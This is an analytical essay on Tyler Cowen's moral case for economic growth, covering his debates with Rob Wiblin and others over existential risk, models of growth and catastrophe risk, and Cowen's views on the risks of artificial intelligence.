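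Counting leisure and clean air doesn't settle how to weigh one person's dollar against another's. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Be Careful About a Stubborn Attachment to Growth*, imagines a policy under which the economy produces one fewer private jet a year, worth 50 million dollars, but 30 million dollars' worth of additional housing. Output falls by 20 million dollars, but the people who get the housing may value a dollar far more than the jet's buyer does, so society may still have gained resources once dollars are weighted by how much people value them.

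Robin Hanson, an economist who has known Cowen for twenty years, complained in his Overcoming Bias post "Stubborn Attachments" that Wealth Plus includes anything good that people could want, so no one can object that growth would harm something good. I think this is the more serious problem. Cowen told Wiblin that growth is a useful goal partly because people can measure it and know when they are failing. That is true of gross domestic product, but much less true of Wealth Plus, because it includes everything worth having.

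### Side effects nobody can predict

A policy with clear benefits will also have countless other effects. Almost any act changes who is born later, so the policy may lead to the birth of a dictator. If nobody can foresee most of an act's consequences, consequentialism may seem useless as a guide.

In his 2006 paper *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, Cowen replies with the case of a terrorist about to detonate a nuclear device in Manhattan. Stopping the attack will change who is born, and might lead to another Hitler. We should stop it anyway, because the immediate harm is enormous and we have no reason to expect the unforeseeable effects to offset it. There is also some chance that the world will end soon for other reasons, in which case only the near-term effects matter.

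The paper treats small benefits differently. The philosopher James Lenman imagined commanders on D-Day choosing between two beaches with no idea which was better, except that landing on one would break a dog's leg. The dog seems a poor reason for choosing the other beach when so much else is at stake. Cowen suggests that many people think two options can be roughly equal in value, so that a slight improvement to one doesn't settle the choice. A large enough benefit does settle it, and he told Wiblin that a much better future is large enough to stand above "the froth of the uncertainty".

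The comparison with Manhattan makes the case for growth policy look stronger than it is, though. The bomb would do immediate, visible damage. A slightly higher growth rate does little at first and becomes important only after several generations, when the unpredictable effects have had just as long to build up. Cowen can still say that growth improves the odds, and that the unpredictable effects are as likely to be good as bad. That seems reasonable to me, but it depends on his estimate of the growth effect being roughly right.

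### Following the rule, and when to stop

Cowen wants societies to follow a rule of putting growth first rather than decide case by case. He told Wiblin that every departure from the rule leaves the distant future far worse off. Wiblin asked whether, if growth matters so much, judging each act separately would lead to the same advice. Cowen said that it "may very well".

Given that answer, the rule adds little in theory, but it may help in practice. Suppose each exception lowers the growth rate by a hundredth of a percentage point. Nobody would notice one exception, and it would leave income a century from now only about 1 per cent lower. A hundred such exceptions would reduce growth from 2 per cent to 1 per cent and cut income a century from now by more than 60 per cent. Someone who added up these losses correctly would not need the rule, but a legislature facing requests from a hundred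 separate lobbies might.

A standard objection to following rules for the sake of good consequences is that a person who cares about consequences should break a rule whenever doing so would do more good, so the view collapses into judging each act by its consequences. Cowen (2011) replies in *Rule Consequentialism Makes Sense After All* that the objection depends on a particular account of which choices are feasible, and wrongly rules out treating the rule itself as the constraint. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* approvingly quotes Brad Hooker's claim that most philosophers remain unpersuaded by defences that start from maximising the good.

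Cowen makes one exception to the goal of growth, for human rights, but he doesn't define them. Coleman Hughes, writing about *Stubborn Attachments* in Quillette, worries that the list of rights could grow without limit, since some people now regard internet access as a human right. Each addition would rule out more growth policies. Hanson lists measures that might encourage longer views, including twenty-year terms in Congress, presidents for life and letting people sell themselves into slavery. He asks whether Cowen's readers would accept these or suddenly discover that they violate somebody's rights. Cowen replied on Twitter that he had already endorsed much of the list, though not presidents for life, and that he wanted readers to stop obsessing over particular policies.

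### Kim's demand for concrete choices

Joshua Kim wanted to obsess over particular policies. In Cato Unbound's *How Liberals Can Be Wrong on Growth but Right on Policy* (2019), he favored a minimum wage of about $15 an hour and more public money for colleges, even at some cost to growth. American income per head would rise from about $60,000 to nearly $90,000 by 2050 even with growth below 2 per cent. He asked why we shouldn't share a little more now, since his grandchildren will be much richer than he is anyway.

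Cowen answered that wise spending on education should raise growth, so the conflict is smaller than Kim supposes, and that his views on specific policies are easy to find online. Kim wasn't satisfied and asked again how the big idea would change even one of Cowen's opinions. The request was reasonable, and Cowen never said what a higher minimum wage would do to growth.

Eli Dourado, an entrepreneur who also took part in the debate, proposed specific policies, including denser building in productive cities, much more immigration, looser safety rules for new technologies, more basic research and an end to steel tariffs. The list supports Cowen's claim that rich countries are far from maximising growth. But by Sumner's standard, many of these policies have level effects, meaning that they raise output once rather than making it grow faster. Abolishing a tariff is one example. Basic research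 is the clearest candidate for raising the growth rate, but its results are also the hardest to predict.

### Does optimism cause growth?

Cowen also sees greater optimism about the future as a possible way to raise growth. In episode 232 of Rationally Speaking, Galef challenged the idea that optimism about technology would help. She suggested that people may have been optimistic after the Second World War because the economy was growing quickly, rather than the other way around. Cowen replied that causation runs both ways, but that this is hard to prove.

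Both halves of his reply seem right. People who expect progress have more reason to start companies and fund research, and people who have just lived through progress have more reason to expect it. Optimism and progress would rise together whichever came first, so the post-war decades don't show which did. But if optimism is mostly an effect of progress, a campaign to make people more optimistic would achieve little. Cowen had similarly told Wiblin seven months earlier that optimism is partly self-fulfilling, and he gave no evidence then either.

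Dourado went further and argued in Cato Unbound that more people should learn to see growth as beautiful, because they would then favour it in their moral thinking and the economy would probably grow faster. Callard doubted this. She named Socrates, Vermeer and Newton as people who had contributed enormously to growth without caring much about it. Cowen questioned whether Vermeer belonged on the list but agreed that people with other motives may do more good than people who set out to maximise it.

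## Where existential risk fits, and why Cowen and Wiblin differ

### Galef's question, asked twice

Galef interviewed Wiblin on Rationally Speaking in February 2019, about two months before she interviewed Cowen. In *An updated view of the best ways to help humanity* (episode 226), they discussed why reducing risk might help the future more than raising growth. Wiblin said that he and Cowen largely agree, but he thinks growth does little to prevent extinction, already receives a vast amount of effort, and may add to the danger.

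When Galef asked Cowen about the difference in episode 232, he replied that the word "sustainable" already gives catastrophic risk heavy weight, and that others had covered the subject.

The first half of his answer explains why the two men agree on so much, since lasting growth requires preventing collapse. But it doesn't settle how someone should divide one career between the two aims, which is roughly what Galef was asking.

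The second half is closer to Wiblin's own way of thinking. Effective altruists look for neglected problems, because one more person usually achieves more where few others are working. Cowen used the same test when he cut the chapters on existential risk after Posner's book came out, but he was choosing what to write about, while Wiblin uses it to choose which problems people should work on. Both can be right, because few philosophers had defended growth at length, even though billions of people contribute to it through their daily work.

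### Where one more person helps most

Wiblin had already made this point to Cowen in September 2018, on Conversations with Tyler. People earn wages or profits from helping the economy grow, so growth attracts effort without moral encouragement. If someone had to choose between raising growth and preventing a war between the United States and China, Wiblin would almost always recommend preventing the war.

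Cowen agreed that the problem was important. He called nuclear weapons "always the number one issue" and said he would be keen for Emergent Ventures, his grant programme, to fund good ideas for making them safer. But he didn't know what an ordinary person who wanted to limit nuclear war should do, whereas most people can at least do something for growth.

Cowen said much the same on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2022. He said that existential risk matters much more than almost anyone thinks, but that there are few good ways to reduce it beyond familiar aims such as supporting science and raising output. He made an exception for a programme to protect the Earth from asteroids. He also doubted that anyone could use longtermism to decide whether the West should be tougher or more cautious over the war in Ukraine, a question that foreign policy specialists were already debating.

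This is a reasonable answer for most of Cowen's readers. It is less convincing as a reply to Wiblin, whose organisation advises people who haven't yet chosen a career. A student can't do much about nuclear weapons today but could spend ten years becoming someone who can.

### Does growth make civilisation safer?

Wiblin's choice between growth and stability would matter less if growth itself prevented collapse. Cowen told him that the two usually go together. A poor society can't defend itself against a richer invader, and many past societies collapsed because they couldn't cope with drought or failing harvests. He thinks stability still depends on growth. He expects that if the United States stopped growing, many free countries would fall or lose their freedom, and debt would reduce spending on science and on protection against asteroids.

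Wiblin accepted that stagnation would be dangerous but doubted that going from 4 per cent growth to 8 per cent would make anyone safer. Cowen answered that America didn't face that choice, since it was growing at only 2.7 per cent during a strong recovery. That is a good reply about America in 2018, but in giving it Cowen conceded that the benefit to safety could stop at some higher growth rate.

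They also disagreed about the Soviet Union, which industrialised very quickly under Stalin. Wiblin asked whether people at the time should have welcomed this. Cowen said it was obviously good on balance, because the Soviets stopped the Nazis. Wiblin replied that it looks good in hindsight, but that in 1949 nobody knew whether the new nuclear standoff would end in disaster. The example supports both of them, because the same growth helped to defeat the Nazis and to create the nuclear standoff.

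Wiblin worried that technology improves faster than the institutions that have to control it. Cowen thinks the reverse is true at present, because countries such as China and India have grown mainly through better management and incentives, using existing technology. But better-run companies don't necessarily make governments better at avoiding war. Cowen's greatest fear is that destructive power will become cheap and portable. In *Tyler Cowen*, a 2020 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he asked what would happen when a nuclear weapon cost 50,000 dollars. Economic growth could help bring the price down.

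But Cowen doesn't think stopping growth is an option. He asked Wiblin to imagine that a society of hobbits would survive and ours would destroy itself. Even then, he argued, nobody knows how to create the hobbit society, and trying would require brutal totalitarianism, which might itself start the war. He would rather improve warning systems and make nuclear arsenals safer. This is a strong argument against trying to end growth, but Wiblin wasn't proposing that.

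### How much future there is to lose

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the time horizon. Wiblin thinks humanity or its successors might eventually settle other galaxies. Because the galaxies are moving apart, the amount of matter such a civilization could ever reach falls by about a billionth each year. If nearly all future value depends on that matter, a year's delay loses about a billionth of that value. An extra one-in-a-billion chance of extinction loses as much on average, so it would be a mistake to accept any greater risk to arrive a year sooner.

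Cowen expects a much smaller future. His best guess in 2018 was about 10 billion people living on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. He thinks the distances in space are too great and the economic reasons for going there too weak, and the absence of visible aliens adds to his pessimism. Mostly he expects war, because even a small chance each year adds up over a long period.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose welfare starts at 1 and rises by 0.02 a year for 500 years, and then everything ends. Average welfare is 6, so the total is 500 × 6 = 3,000. If society were a year further ahead throughout, welfare would be 0.02 higher in every year, adding 500 × 0.02 = 10 to the total. Extinction at the start would lose the whole 3,000, so an initial extinction risk of about 10/3,000, or 1 in 300, would cancel the gain.

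The table repeats the calculation for other horizons. Its last column replaces the one-year head start with a lasting increase in growth, so welfare rises by 0.021 a year instead of 0.02. If welfare follows the logarithm of income, this is roughly a tenth of a percentage point of extra economic growth.

| Years left | Total welfare | Gain from being a year ahead | Break-even risk for a year's head start | Break-even risk for lasting faster growth |
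|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 41 |
| 500 | 3,000 | 10 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 25 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 million | 200 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 21 |
| 50,000 | 25 million | 1,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 21 |

The acceptable risk shrinks as the future gets longer if the benefit is only a head start, and Wiblin's conclusion follows. But it hardly changes if the benefit is a lasting rise in growth, because a longer future then increases the benefit as well as the potential loss. The distinction between level effects and growth effects therefore matters as much here as in the case for growth.

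Wiblin can reply that growth must stop because, as he told Cowen, people will eventually find the best possible use for all the matter and energy they can reach. Suppose that welfare in the example can't rise above 11, the level it reaches after 500 years, and that civilisation lasts a million years in all. Faster growth now would bring welfare to that ceiling only 24 years sooner, and the break-even risk falls to about 1 in 92,000. Cowen answered that the world will end before we reach any such plateau.

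### What a short horizon costs Cowen

Cowen's pessimism about humanity's survival protects his argument from Wiblin's, but it also removes much of the future that makes growth so valuable. He told Patel in 2020 that the argument of *Stubborn Attachments* needs a horizon that is neither too long nor too short. If it is too long, we should care only about safety, and if it is too short, growth has no time to compound. He recalled estimating, half-jokingly, that humanity has another 700 or 800 years. He probably gave that estimate in the Stanford lecture on the book that the Mercatus Center's *Is Economic Growth a Moral Imperative?* dates to 5 November 2019.

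Cowen's estimates don't fit together very closely. In 2018 he said there was at least a 10 per cent chance of a collapse into something like *Mad Max* within a thousand years. If the yearly risk were constant and added up to 10 per cent over that period, civilisation would last about 9,500 years on average. An average of 750 years would imply a nearly three in four chance that it ends within a thousand years. He hasn't contradicted himself, because 10 per cent was his minimum and he expects the yearly risk to rise this century. But his view that the horizon falls in the convenient middle range depends on very rough guesses.

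If the danger never goes away, reducing it for a single year achieves little, because the people saved face the same danger the next year. *High risk, low reward* argues along these lines that a high level of existential risk makes reducing that risk much less valuable. If the invented example has a 1 in 500 chance of extinction every year instead of a fixed end date, removing this year's risk completely is worth about 11 units, and being a year ahead is worth about 10. With a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the figures are about 201 and 200. Growth and safety are still worth almost the same, even though the expected future is twenty times longer.

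The result changes if someone can reduce the risk permanently. Halving it from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000 for good raises the expected total from about 5,500 to 21,000. Cowen's argument therefore depends on the risk being both high and hard to reduce permanently. He seems to believe it is hard to reduce, since he says that a major war will come given enough time.

Cowen conceded that he couldn't refute historical pessimism. He also accepted that if civilisation were likely to end quite soon, maximising growth would no longer be the right goal. People would be left with "a kind of brute deontology", meaning rules about right and wrong with no distant future to consider.

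Cowen also raised a problem with his own use of expected value. He agreed with Wiblin that even a 10 per cent chance of a glorious future should weigh heavily. But with only a 1 per cent chance, he said, he might be offering a new version of Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of an infinite reward should persuade people to believe in God. Two years later he gave the same reason for resisting space optimism, saying that a moral view should work for humans on Earth.

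Cowen and Wiblin probably differ most deeply over how much weight to give small chances of enormous outcomes. Cowen counts the chance of long-run progress even though he may be wrong about it, but he largely sets aside the smaller chance of settling the galaxy, where the stakes are vastly greater. There may be good reasons to ignore very small probabilities, but he hasn't said how small they must be. His dislike of the conclusion doesn't show that the probability of settling the galaxy is small.

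### A model in which growth reduces risk

Economists have studied whether faster growth makes extinction more or less likely. Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, suggested that we may be living in a "time of perils", able to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In his model, faster growth raises the risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, reproduced the abstract of his paper in *Existential risk and growth* (2019) and called the latest version "self-recommending" in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025).

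The later versions are joint work with the economist Philip Trammell. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two reasons why speeding up all technology together could reduce the total risk. The simpler one concerns the time spent at each level of technology. Let A be the level of technology and h(A) the yearly risk of catastrophe from merely having it, as with a stockpile of nuclear weapons. Adding up the risk over time gives

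H = ∫ h(A) dt

and the chance of surviving is e^(−H). If technology advances at speed v, it spends dA/v years passing through each small step dA, so

H = ∫ [h(A)/v] dA

Doubling the speed of progress, v, halves the cumulative risk, H. Suppose a society faces a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year until it invents something that makes it safe. If the invention takes a century, H is 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe is about 18 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the invention takes fifty years, H is 0.1 and the chance is about 9.5 per cent. If progress stops before the invention, catastrophe is eventually certain.

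Their other reason is that richer people will give up more for safety. If well-being is the logarithm of consumption, measured in multiples of the level at which life is barely worth living, someone who consumes ten times that level has 2.3 units of well-being a year, and someone who consumes a hundred times that level has 4.6. Giving up 1 per cent of consumption lowers each person's well-being by the same 0.01 units, but the richer person has twice as much to lose by dying. A government that acts on these preferences will spend a growing share of income on safety. Risk may then rise and later fall as the country gets richer, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

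Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. This supports Cowen's claim that growth and stability go together, for a reason that doesn't depend on foreign invaders.

The result assumes that dangerous technology already exists and that progress leads somewhere safer. Other risks come from each new step in technology, as when an experiment goes wrong. If each step carries a fixed risk, speed doesn't change the total, since society takes the same steps either way, but speed raises the total if rushing makes each step more dangerous. Aschenbrenner also found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly becomes less productive.

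Rivalry between countries is a more serious problem for the argument from wealth. A contributor to *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the early model, objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. The United States and the Soviet Union both grew much richer during the Cold War while building enough warheads to destroy each other. Two rivals may not spend their extra wealth on safety as a single planner would.

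The model also doesn't show that growth is the best use of effort, so Wiblin could accept it and still advise the next inventor to work on safety. In an earlier model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that growth isn't bad in itself in this model, but it is less valuable than safety and competes with it for inventors.

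### Cowen on artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence is the hardest case for Cowen's view because it could both raise growth and end it. Cowen told Wiblin in 2018 that AI would probably be among the next great general-purpose technologies. He expected it to bring a burst of growth and then another slowdown, as fossil fuels and machines had done. He was already worried about its use in surveillance.

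In his 2022 conversation with Patel, Cowen doubted that anyone could do much about the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of work). He compared it to handling dangerous viruses, where the sloppiest people cause the disaster, and said those people won't be attending a class on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Patel pointed out that the leading companies, such as OpenAI, seemed to care more about alignment than others did. Cowen replied that this wouldn't matter, because less careful successors would arrive ten years later.

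Cowen's prediction of a ten-year delay is a reason to think that careful companies could help, because ten years could matter a great deal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a period of rapid AI progress in which danger comes partly from the level of capability and partly from sudden jumps. Its baseline assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe without a pause, with the two sources contributing equally. A year of safety research multiplies the danger at every later level by about 0.36. If developers could complete that year before facing any danger, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 39 per cent. These figures rest on assumptions chosen for the model, and the benefit depends on whether careless developers would use the research.

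Buying such a delay may be difficult. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) derives a formula for how much later a milestone arrives when developers put a smaller share of their resources into making AI more capable:

e^(γt′) − 1 = M(e^(γt) − 1)

Here t is the original number of years to the milestone, t′ is the new number, M measures the cut in research and γ reflects how fast research resources are growing. Suppose the milestone is four years away, γ is 0.5 and M is 2. The cut then delays the milestone by only fifteen months, to about 5.2 years away, because resources grow so quickly that they soon make up for it.

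Cowen set out his position more fully in a March 2023 blog post, "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history". He argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a change as large as AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. He regarded extinction as one distant possibility among many and thought we should go ahead with AI. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that complete uncertainty about a danger is no reason to assume things will turn out fine. Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make a probability small. Cowen's better argument is that other countries will develop AI whatever we do, but that concerns whether we can control the risk, not how large it is.

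In January 2025, Cowen told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI might add only about half a percentage point to yearly growth, because people and institutions would be slow to adopt it. In the invented 500-year example, an extra half-point for the whole period would raise total welfare from 3,000 to 3,625, enough to offset a one-in-six chance of immediate extinction. If the extra growth lasted only forty years, the break-even risk would be about 1 in 32. Few people would knowingly let a company take either chance with everyone's lives. A right not to be exposed to such a gamble would rule it out, but it's unclear from Cowen's short list of rights whether anyone has one.
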